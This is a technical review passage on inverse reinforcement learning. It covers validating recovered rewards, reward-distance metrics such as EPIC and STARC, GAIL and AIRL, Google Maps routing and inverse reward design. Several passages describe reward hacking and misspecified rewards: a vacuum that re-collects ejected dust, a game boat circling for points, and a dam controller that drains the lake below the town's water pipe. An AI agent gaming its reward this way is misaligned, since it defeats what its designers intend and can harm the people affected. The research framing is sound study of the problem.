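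The result also depends on the list of features. The operator with totals of −7 for floods and −6 for shortfall looked inefficient because the middle policy did better on both. But that operator may have kept releases steady to help boats downstream. If the middle policy's releases are less steady, adding steadiness as a feature makes the operator's policy efficient. With enough features, almost any policy would count as efficient. The comparison is also unfair if the computed policies use weather information that the operator did not have.

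### Training an agent on the recovered reward

A more demanding test is to train an agent on the recovered reward and watch how it behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that a bad reward can pass this test. Suppose an agent can reach A, B or C, and the user likes A best and C least. The recovered reward also ranks A first, but it ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, and nobody notices the error until something blocks the way to A and the agent heads for C.

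A good reward can also fail, because the learning algorithm may not find the best policy. This may have happened with the largest group of drivers in the highway study. To find the cause of a failure, an analyst can compare the agent's return with the expert's under the recovered reward. If the agent's return is lower, the algorithm has missed a better policy, and the test is inconclusive. If it is higher but the agent's behaviour is absurd, the reward is probably wrong. In small problems, the analyst can rule out a failure by the algorithm by solving Bellman's equation exactly.

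The performance of an agent trained alongside the reward can also be misleading, because the agent may do well even if the reward is flawed. Gleave and colleagues studied a simulated maze in which the agent must move around a wall to reach a goal. One method they tested, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a reward and a policy together. Two versions of it produced policies with average true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But when the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. They suggest that the rewards were reasonable only for the movements that the original policies made.

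### Rewards that pick up coincidences

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how badly a learned reward can fail in training a robot even when it predicts preferences well. They learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, not from an expert's decisions, but the same problem can arise with either. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they generated about 52,000 comparisons from a known reward and learned a reward from them. They then tested the learned reward on new comparisons and used it to train a robot.

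| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun. This behavior earned 45.0 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward earned only 3.4, so the learning algorithm did not cause the failure.

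In most of the recorded trajectories for the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient from the front. The learned reward should have depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it depended partly on their signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The two quantities were correlated in the data, so the error hardly affected accuracy. But when the robot acted to maximise the reward, it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

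A dam archive could mislead in the same way. If the lake has always stayed close to its reference level, "lower is safer" may fit the record about as well as "keep water out of the town square". An agent trained on the first goal might keep draining the lake long after the town was safe.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the arm's joints, greatly improved performance in the reaching task but raised accuracy only slightly. Some learned rewards with accuracy above 99% still produced bad policies. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting more varied data and asking for further comparisons during learning, so that the data include cases where quantities that usually change together do not.

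Retraining can also fail when the reward is correct, because the agent may learn a coincidence instead of the goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right, so agents could learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

### Warning signs in the weights

Some problems are visible before anyone trains an agent. When one feature gets all the weight, as happened with the driver Craig, the features probably do not describe what the expert was trading off, because few people with several objectives ignore all but one of them.

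It also helps to convert the weights into exchange rates and ask whether anyone would accept those trades. A flood weight of zero implies that the operator would let the whole town flood to save the farms a litre of water. Rust's myopic model of Zurcher looked implausible for a similar reason.

A recovered goal is also suspect if its weights change substantially when an analyst re-estimates them after leaving out a few years of data or adding information that the operator uses, such as the snowpack. If the flood weight jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 when the snowpack is added to the state, the earlier estimate probably mixed the operator's priorities with a response to snow.

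Stable weights do not prove that the features are good, though. If the lake is high exactly when the inflow is fast, a penalty on the level and a penalty on the inflow are interchangeable. The algorithm may split the weight between them the same way every time only because of how it breaks ties.

A neural-network reward has no such weights to inspect, so Tien and colleagues measured how the reward changed when they changed each input slightly. In the reaching task, they found that the reward rose along one axis when it should have fallen.

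### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In computer experiments, researchers know the true reward and can measure how far the recovered one is from it. Simple subtraction would count harmless differences of scale and potential shaping, which Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), ignores. It starts by converting each reward to a standard form:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\big(m(s') - m_0\big)$$

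Here *m*(*s*) is the average reward in state *s* when the action and tomorrow's state are drawn at random and independently, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the average of *m* over randomly drawn states. A potential changes the reward itself and the averages by amounts that cancel, so every shaped version of a reward has the same standard form. The analyst then chooses a collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over it. The distance is

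$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC does not use the transition probabilities. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue that a distance should, because they determine which policies a reward favours. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and it is a family of distances. One version starts with any fixed policy π, such as choosing at random, and computes the value *V*<sup>π</sup> of each state under that policy:

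$$c(R)(s,a) = R(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

This removes potential shaping and any differences that average out over the possible next states. The analyst divides each result by its overall size to remove differences in scale, then measures the distance between the two.

The two-level lake shows why the transitions matter. The true reward was 0.5 for releasing and 0 for holding. The shaped reward led to the same decisions on the usual lake but different ones in a drought. If π chooses each action half the time, both rewards become 0.25 for releasing and −0.25 for holding on the usual lake, so their distance is zero. In the drought, the true reward gives the same two values, but the shaped one becomes −0.2 for releasing and 0.2 for holding, so the two are exact opposites after rescaling.

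EPIC also gives a distance of zero if the coverage distribution contains only transitions from the usual lake. If the distribution instead gives equal weight to every combination of today's level, action and tomorrow's level, possible or not, the distance is 0.84. Broad coverage can therefore reveal a problem that does not appear under the original conditions. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that broad coverage also tests a learned reward on transitions unlike those in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

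Gleave and colleagues tested how much coverage matters with a reward they called Mirage, which was correct except near one spot in the maze, where it was higher than at the goal. When they used transitions from random movement, which rarely reached that spot, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017. Adding an expert's movements raised the distance to 0.397. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4, as badly as those trained on the AIRL rewards.

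The main attraction of both distances is that they limit how much an agent can lose by using the wrong reward. Suppose an agent switches from policy π<sub>1</sub> to π<sub>2</sub> because π<sub>2</sub> does at least as well under the recovered reward *R̂*. For any STARC distance *d*, its loss under the true reward *R*\* satisfies

$$J(\pi_1,R^*) - J(\pi_2,R^*) \le U\left(\max_{\pi}J(\pi,R^*) - \min_{\pi}J(\pi,R^*)\right)d(R^*,\hat R)$$

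where *U* is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that a large distance means some switch of this kind would be costly. A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

EPIC's bound covers unseen environments but is much looser. It limits the loss to 16*K*‖*R*\*‖/(1 − γ) times the distance, where *K* grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the best policies make. When γ is 0.99, the multiplier is 1,600*K*‖*R*\*‖. Skalse and colleagues object that the bound can exceed the most an agent could gain or lose. A large EPIC distance also does not guarantee harm, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference.

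In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Larger problems require estimating the distance from samples, and these estimates can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped version was about 0.9, although the correct value was 0 and the maximum was 2. The estimates still ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order.

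Neither distance can validate the weights of a human expert, because there is no true reward to put into the formula. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from different methods or datasets, reasoning that a result is more likely to be right if several methods agree on it. But methods that share a bad list of features can all make the same mistake. Simulated operators with known weights, like Mason's, can test the algorithm, but not whether real operators behave as it assumes.

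### Predicting behaviour after a change

The most convincing evidence comes from predicting what people do under conditions that the analyst did not use to estimate their preferences. In 1997, Mexico introduced PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To measure its effect, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group.

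Todd and Wolpin (2003; journal version 2006), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, used this experiment to test a dynamic discrete choice model. Each year, the couples in the model decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. Todd and Wolpin estimated the couples' preferences from the control villages, and from the other villages before the payments began, so the data contained no example of a school subsidy. But a family that sends a child to school gives up the wages the child could earn. These wages varied, and how families responded to the differences indicates how they would respond to a payment for attendance.

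With the payments, the predicted attendance rate for girls aged 12 to 15 was 74.9%, and the observed rate was 74.4%. For boys, the rates were 77.1% and 76.3%. The agreement is this close partly by luck, since the comparison covered only about 220 girls and 260 boys, and chance could easily shift the observed rates by three percentage points.

Predicting the effect of the payments is a stricter test than predicting attendance, because most of these children would have gone to school anyway. For girls, different analyses of the experiment estimated an effect of 7.9 to 10.3 percentage points. The model predicted 10.1 for the treated villages and slightly less than that range for the control villages. For boys, the model predicted effects about as large as for girls, but the measured effects were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. Its predicted attendance rate for boys was accurate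 partly because it tended to underestimate attendance without payments, which offset the overestimated effect. The model also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 percentage points among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school.

Even a perfect score would not have shown whether the recovered preferences would predict behaviour if the transition probabilities changed, for example if pupils became less likely to fail a grade. The experiment tests how families weigh money against schooling. Like a fine for flooding, the payment mainly adds a known amount to the reward for an action, and potential shaping does not alter predictions about the effect of such a payment.

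Other tests of this kind have had mixed results. Todd and Wolpin's 2023 survey describes a study of teachers in rural India by Duflo, Hanna and Ryan. A model estimated from teachers whose pay depended on attendance accurately predicted the attendance of teachers on a fixed salary. Angelucci and Attanasio applied a simpler model of food spending to the cash-transfer programme PROGRESA in Mexican cities. The model predicted that families would spend a smaller share of their budget on food, but the share rose. They suspect the prediction failed because the programme paid women, while the model treated each household as a single decision-maker. An analyst who treats a succession of dam managers as one operator makes a similar assumption.

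Another test is whether a model of goals predicts better than a purely statistical one. Todd and Wolpin cite a 1992 study in which the model of goals better predicted what happened when a firm offered older workers a bonus to retire. In Keane and Wolpin's work on young men's careers, the model of goals was better at forecasting white-collar employment but worse at forecasting blue-collar employment.

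The Mexican test was unusually informative because random assignment made the families' preferences alike, on average, in both groups of villages. A water authority could estimate its operator's weights from the years before engineers enlarged the dam's outlet, then predict later releases. If the predictions failed, the original weights might have been wrong, or the operator's priorities might have changed. The authority could make a change of priorities much less likely by asking the same operator to manage a simulated lake with the original outlet and with the enlarged one, in random order, over a few days.

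## Do recovered rewards train better agents?

To train an agent with a recovered reward, researchers record an expert's demonstrations, infer a reward from them, and let the agent practise, usually in a simulator, until it collects as much of that reward as it can. This takes far more computing than copying, so it is worthwhile only if it produces a better agent. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that reinforcement learning may need thousands or millions of steps of practice, while an agent that copies the expert learns directly from the examples.

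A recovered reward can be expected to train a better agent than cloning does, partly because a clone's mistakes accumulate. If a clone of the dam operator releases slightly too little water, the lake may rise to a level that never occurs in the archive. The clone has no examples for that level, so it is likely to make another mistake. Suppose a clone makes a mistake on one step in a thousand and never recovers from the first one. On average, it will be off course for about 5 of the first 100 steps and 19 of the first 200, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of steps spent off course. An agent that practises with a reward experiences the consequences of its mistakes and can learn to correct them. It can also practise again with the same reward when circumstances change.

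When a designer can state the goal exactly, as in chess, inferring the goal from expert decisions could only introduce errors. A recovered reward is more likely to beat a hand-written one on tasks that people do well but whose goal they cannot put into a formula.

### Aerobatic helicopters

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm to help a model helicopter about 1.4 metres long learn flips, rolls and "funnels", which are fast sideways circles with the nose or tail pointing at the centre. The reward's 24 features were all penalties. They covered deviations from a target flight path, use of the controls, sudden changes in the controls, and errors that built up over time.

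The researchers recorded a pilot's flight and ran the algorithm to find the weights, but the weights it produced along the way were "often unsafe to fly on the helicopter". The dam example suggests why. The algorithm's first weights there treated floods as good, which was harmless only because the lake was simulated. The researchers therefore compared the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and manually adjusted the weights for the features that differed most. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it had not done under the pilot, so they increased the penalty for sudden changes in the controls.

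With these weights, the helicopter completed the first autonomous low-speed flips and rolls and the first autonomous funnels. It flew twelve funnel circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can maintain that accuracy for only one or two circuits. The pilot's demonstrations clearly helped, but people did much of the inference meant for the algorithm.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, used demonstrations mainly to learn the target path, which the team had previously written by hand. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept about five of the best. They treated these as imperfect versions of one intended flight. Their program alternated between aligning the attempts in time and estimating the intended flight, while keeping the estimate consistent with the helicopter's physics.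 A simple average would not have worked, because the attempts ran at different speeds and the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable.

Once the team had a good target path, the exact reward mattered much less. A wide range of penalties for leaving the path worked well, probably because the helicopter could follow it almost exactly. The clearest success was the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail pointing down, like an upside-down pendulum. The team had repeatedly failed to write a path for this manoeuvre by hand, but the helicopter flew the learned path on the first attempt. The pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

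The researchers had also used the demonstrations to improve their model of how the helicopter moves, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the learned target. The goal was also narrow, because a reward for staying close to a path does not specify what the helicopter should do when something blocks the path.

### Copying with the help of a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, question whether an agent needs a recovered reward. They argue that if the aim is to act like the expert, it is wasteful to solve many reinforcement learning problems just to find a reward that still does not specify how to act.

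They show what maximum causal entropy achieves if the reward can be any function of state and action. An agent trained on the recovered reward ends up with the same *occupancy measure* as the expert:

$$\rho_{\pi}(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The occupancy measure of a policy π is the expected discounted number of times that π reaches state *s* and takes action *a*. Multiplying it by a feature's value and summing over all states and actions gives that feature's expectation. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, whereas many policies can share the same feature expectations.

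Matching the occupancy measure exactly would be a mistake with a limited archive, because the agent would have to avoid every combination of state and action that happens to be missing. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, instead measures the difference with a classifier. They adapted this idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the loop, which works as follows:

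1. Let the agent act in the environment, and record its states and actions.
2. Train a classifier *D*(*s*, *a*) to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the agent.
3. Change the agent's policy slightly so that the classifier more often mistakes its behaviour for the expert's.
4. Repeat until the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

The full problem is

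$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\right] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where *H*(π) is the discounted entropy of the agent's choices and λ controls how strongly the method favours random policies.

Suppose the operator releases water on 80% of high-lake mornings, the agent does so on 50%, and both see such mornings equally often. The best classifier estimates the probability *D* that an action came from the operator as 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 for a release and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29 for a hold. The agent's reward is −log(1 − *D*), which is 0.96 for releasing and 0.34 for holding, so the agent starts to release more often. When it reaches 80%, *D* is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for both actions, so the reward no longer favors either one.

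GAIL avoids much of the build-up of errors because the agent practises in the environment and gets more reward when it returns to situations typical of the expert. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL outperformed competing methods by a wide margin on simulated physical tasks. Unlike a clone, however, the agent needs an environment to practise in.

However, GAIL does not recover the expert's goal. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that the fully trained classifier outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so it is useless as a reward. If the environment changes, only the old policy is left, with no reward for training a new one.

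### Getting a reward out of the classifier

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, makes the classifier's score contain a reward. It builds the agent's own policy into the classifier, so that training only has to find the function *f*:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp\{f(s,a,s')\}}{\exp\{f(s,a,s')\} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

When the agent matches the expert, *D* is 0.5, so exp{*f*} must equal the expert's probability of taking the action. If *f* can be any function of state and action, the result is therefore log π<sub>E</sub>(*a* | *s*), which mixes the expert's goal with the environment. AIRL tries to separate the two by splitting *f* into a reward *g* and a shaping term that uses a potential *h*:

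$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The restriction of *g* to the state is essential. If *g* could also depend on the action, it could absorb the shaping and leave *h* with nothing to do. With the restriction, Fu and colleagues prove that *g* equals the true reward up to a constant and *h* equals the value of each state up to a constant. The proof requires several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
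- Each action has a certain outcome.
- The states are linked. Two states are linked directly if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all states.
- The expert follows the softmax policy of maximum causal entropy, and training finds the best classifier and policy.

The two-level lake violates the first condition, because releasing water earns 0.5 at either level. A reward of 0.556 for a low lake and 0 for a high one still reproduces the operator's decisions, since releasing leads to a low lake tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5 today. But this reward makes a low lake the goal, when the operator wants to supply the farms. In a drought that keeps the lake low whatever the operator does, an agent with this reward would have no reason to release water. On a real lake, an analyst could include yesterday's release in the state to let the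 reward depend on the water delivered. The random inflow would still violate the second condition.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. They recovered a reward from an ant that ran forwards, then disabled and shrank two of its front legs and trained a new policy on the recovered reward. The healthy ant had run sideways, but the disabled one learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs. GAIL produced no reward for retraining, so the researchers tested its original policy on the disabled ant. The table compares these results with tests in which nothing changed. Scores are averages over five runs, and each row has its own scale.

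| Robot | AIRL, reward depends only on state | GAIL | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, unchanged | 1,089.3 | 1,358.7 | 1,537.9 |
| Half-cheetah (a two-legged runner), unchanged | 891.9 | 1,642.8 | 1,811.2 |
| Ant with two legs disabled | 130.3 | −58.8 | 315.5 |

After the injury, the ant did clearly better with the recovered reward than by copying, although it earned only 41% of what it could earn with the true reward. Copying was better when the robot stayed the same. AIRL caught up with GAIL on the unchanged robots when *g* could also depend on the action, scoring 1,238.6 for the ant and 1,839.8 for the half-cheetah. But on small random problems, agents using this kind of reward did only slightly better than random behaviour after the transition probabilities changed. A designer therefore has to choose between a reward that works best in the original environment and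 one that is more likely to transfer.

Later results with altered ants are mixed. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports scores close to the expert's with a successor to AIRL, but *f-IRL* (2020) could not reproduce AIRL's published score on the disabled ant. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant with legs twice the normal length. Agents trained from scratch on finished AIRL rewards also did badly in Gleave and colleagues' maze, even though the maze had not changed. AIRL's rewards can transfer, but these results give little reason to rely on that transfer.

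### Google Maps

In route planning, a recovered reward has a practical advantage over a copied policy because travellers can keep the same preferences when their destinations change. A reward table needs one entry for each turn from one road segment to another, whereas a policy table needs an entry for each turn and each destination. On a network with 200 million road segments, the policy table would be 200 million times as large.

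*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) recovered a reward from 110 million trips. Google can compute this reward once for every road, store the results, and then use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request. The largest version had 360 million parameters. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust described this work as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they knew of.

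The trips came from people navigating with Google Maps over two weeks. The researchers trained on trips from some dates and tested on trips from others. They counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. They mainly compared the recovered reward with a hand-written one that combined predicted travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

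For driving worldwide, the share of correct routes rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% gain was for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in nine cities. The table gives the share of correct routes in those cities.

| Reward | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
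| Recovered, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Recovered, neural network and a parameter for each road | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The hand-tuned penalties made the two-wheeler routes slightly worse than using travel time alone, which shows how hard it can be to write a good reward even for a familiar task. Recovering the weights of a simple sum improved routes for both groups but accounted for less than half of the total gain. Much of the rest came from giving each road its own parameter.

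Some of these parameters correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the hand-tuned reward produced routes with a long detour. The recovered reward favours the gated road. This correction is useful, but it reflects a fact about one road rather than a preference of drivers, so it would not help on a newly built road.

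The 16% improvement is in how often the recommended route exactly matched the driven one, not in how good travellers found their journeys. A route with one different turn counts as wrong, however good it is. When the researchers measured how much the two routes overlapped, the worldwide score rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%. The drivers were also using navigation at the time, so their routes may partly reflect Google Maps' own directions.

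Inverse methods did not always beat the hand-written reward either. A maximum-margin method with a weighted sum of features got 42.4% of driving routes right in the nine cities, and the hand-tuned penalties got 42.7%. Barnes and colleagues did not compare their reward with a copied policy, because a policy that depends on the destination would have taken too much computation to run.

Several changes made the scale possible. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They made training 2.7 times as fast by simplifying the road network, for example by merging segments where the driver has no choice of turn. Their new algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, also saved time by changing the model of how people choose routes. Maximum entropy considers every possible route all the way to the destination. The new algorithm uses softmax choices for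 only a limited number of steps, then assumes the driver takes the best route, which a standard route-finding program can compute quickly.

Ten softmax steps worked best, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, thinking carefully about the next few turns and only roughly about the rest. Accuracy was only about 0.2 percentage points higher than with the next-best inverse method, so the choice of algorithm mattered mainly for speed. Even so, training the final worldwide reward took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

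### Vehicles that travel side by side

Most projects have far less data. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) wanted two wheelchair-like vehicles to travel together so that their passengers could talk. They recorded 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people in an office corridor. The reward penalised deviations from preferred values of quantities such as speed, distance between the vehicles and position in the corridor.

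The researchers fitted the weights with a version of maximum entropy. At each sampled moment, a program generated possible movements for the next three seconds and identified the one closest to what the driver did. The researchers then chose the weights that made these closest matches as probable as possible under a softmax model. The typical probability of the closest match was 3.5% with the fitted weights (average log-likelihood −3.346), 2.3% with equal weights (−3.786) and 0.8% with random choice (−4.774). When the researchers repeatedly fitted the weights without one pair of drivers and tested them on that pair, the average log-likelihood was −3.360, so the weights worked almost as well for new drivers.

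Yet several weights in the vehicles' final planner differ from the fitted ones. Four of the eight are whole numbers, which suggests someone set them by hand. Morales and Ferreri explain that fitting choices at single moments cannot reveal problems that build up during a journey, such as vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. The usual maximum entropy loop might have caught some of these problems, because it runs the policy forward over whole journeys.

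The researchers also used fixed rules, rather than the reward, to enforce safety. These rules block any movement that would leave a vehicle unable to brake before hitting something, regardless of the reward weights. In 48 simulated runs, no vehicle hit a wall or a cone.

The simulated vehicles were side by side and close enough for conversation 81% to 92% of the time in a clear corridor, depending on the direction of travel, compared with 53% to 56% for the human drivers. They achieved the designers' main aim better than the drivers they learned from, but partly because the reward allowed only one preferred distance. The drivers kept switching between riding abreast and riding closer together on a diagonal. The vehicles settled between the two, so they did not learn any reason the drivers may have had for switching.

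Morales and Ferreri compared fitted and equal weights only as predictors of drivers' choices. Testing whether the fitted weights also make the vehicles drive better would require running the same planner, with the same safety rules, under the fitted weights, the equal weights and the final adjusted weights.

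## Can it correct a reward that a designer wrote badly?

Designers often write a reward function by hand instead of inferring it from an expert, and they may leave out something they care about. Researchers call the handwritten function a *proxy reward*, and they call the function that expresses what the designers want the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation.

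Leaving a penalty out of a reward does no harm until the agent can gain from the omission. Suppose a designer writes a reward for the dam that penalizes floods and shortages, but not exposing the pipe that supplies the town's drinking water. The reward works well in tests that simulate only years when the lake stays above the pipe. But in a severe drought, the controller can drain the lake below the pipe to give the farms more water, which raises its reward.

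An agent can also collect a reward in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles to gather points instead of finishing the race.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular environments in mind and adjust it until the agent behaves well there. The finished reward is good evidence of what they want in those environments but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere. Inverse reward design infers the true reward from the reward function they wrote and a model of the environment they wrote it for, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour.

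Let *w̃* be the weights the designer wrote and ψ(*w̃*) the feature expectations of an agent trained on them in the design environment. The probability that the true weights are *w* is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\{\beta\, w\cdot\psi(\tilde w)\}}{\sum_{\tilde w'}\exp\{\beta\, w\cdot\psi(\tilde w')\}}\;P(w)$$

This is the softmax choice model again, but the person now chooses which reward to write instead of which action to take. The sum covers every reward the designer could have written, and β measures how reliably the designer picks a good one.

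Suppose the designer can write three rewards, which lead to the low, middle and full lake from the earlier example, and picks the one that leads to the middle level. If flood weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 seemed equally likely beforehand and β is 1, this choice raises the probability that the true weight is 0.5 from 33% to 54%. It does not change the probability that the designer cares about the drinking-water pipe, because none of the three rewards would have exposed the pipe in the simulated years.

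The sum is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of possible written rewards instead of all of them. The other trains an agent on the written reward in the design environment, treats its behaviour as if it were β demonstrations by an expert, and runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them.

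### Planning for what the designer forgot

Knowing that a weight is uncertain does not by itself make an agent careful. If the pipe's weight could equally well be anything from −10 to 10, it averages zero, and an agent that plans with the average reward will drain the lake just as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case among a sample of likely weights:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{t}\ \min_{w}\ w\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

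Here ξ is the trajectory the agent plans. The formula uses the worst weights at each step separately. This worked better than using one set of weights for the whole trajectory, probably because no single set in a small sample was the worst for every kind of terrain.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a feature does not change which policy is best on average, but it can change which one looks safest. If an option's features are all zero, its reward is zero under any weights, so the agent will choose it unless another option has a positive reward under every sampled set of weights. Measuring rewards relative to the feature totals from the design environment worked best in the tests.

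The main test was a simulated grid called Lavaland. Using a map without lava, the designer wrote a reward for reaching a target and preferring dirt to grass. The agents were then tested on maps that were 5% lava. Agents that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while agents that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning mostly avoided it. In another version, two sensors had always given matching readings during design, but on the new maps one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The agent that planned for the worst case went to the real target, where the two readings matched.

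In a harder version, the agent had no lava detector, only 50 measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to the measurements, because rewards that penalised lava's unusual measurements were equally consistent with the design environment. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which could label lava as the target.

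The cautious agent avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. At the dam, it might refuse to use a new spillway that would make everyone safer. The method also fails if the set of possible rewards contains nothing close to the true one. For example, if the reward's only features are floods and shortages, no choice of weights will make the agent protect the pipe.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a different source of uncertainty. It trains several networks to estimate action values and treats disagreement between them, or between people's ratings, as a warning. This assumes that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be, but networks trained on the same incomplete reward could all assign a high value to draining the lake.

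### Getting better evidence from the designer

When a designer wants one reward to work in many environments, fixing the agent's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. They treat each reward as independent evidence about the true one, so they compute the combined posterior by multiplying the probabilities of all the written rewards.

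They tested this with 30 people on a grid task and 60 on a simulated robot arm. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing a joint one. The *regret* in new environments, meaning the true reward lost compared with the best policy, was 69.8% lower. Separate rewards still did better when the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the joint reward, so the gain did not come only from the inference.

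In further experiments, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The two approaches did about equally well when each environment contained all five terrain types, or only two. Separate rewards saved time with five environments, but not clearly with three, seven or nine. The participants also had an easier task than real designers, because the researchers showed them the path the agent should take.

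A reward that works well in a few environments still shows only which behaviour is best in those environments. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) learn about the designer's other preferences by asking the designer to choose between flawed rewards. In their example, Alice wrote a reward that leads the program to correctly pick a $7 nonstop flight, but she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The program offers her two rewards, one that would make it pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it pick an $8 daytime flight. If the two flights are otherwise alike and she chooses the second reward, she must be willing to pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

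With simulated designers, as few as five questions about small, randomly chosen sets of rewards led to better performance in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the most informative questions improved performance further. Real designers may find the questions harder, especially when both rewards in a question lead to bad behaviour in different ways.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) describe a program that searches for environments that expose flaws in a reward before the agent meets them in use. It proposes the environment where the designer's next reward should most reduce uncertainty about the true reward. They tested it on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. With simulated designers, the program led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded roads. Some of the most useful environments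 looked easy. In one, the current reward made the car crash on a road with only two other vehicles.

The researchers also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards for this task. The program's suggestions led to the fewest failures on tests such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. But the program can only propose environments that its simulator can produce. If the simulated lake can't fall below the drinking-water pipe, the program's suggestions won't reveal the missing penalty.

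### Rules that experts follow but never state

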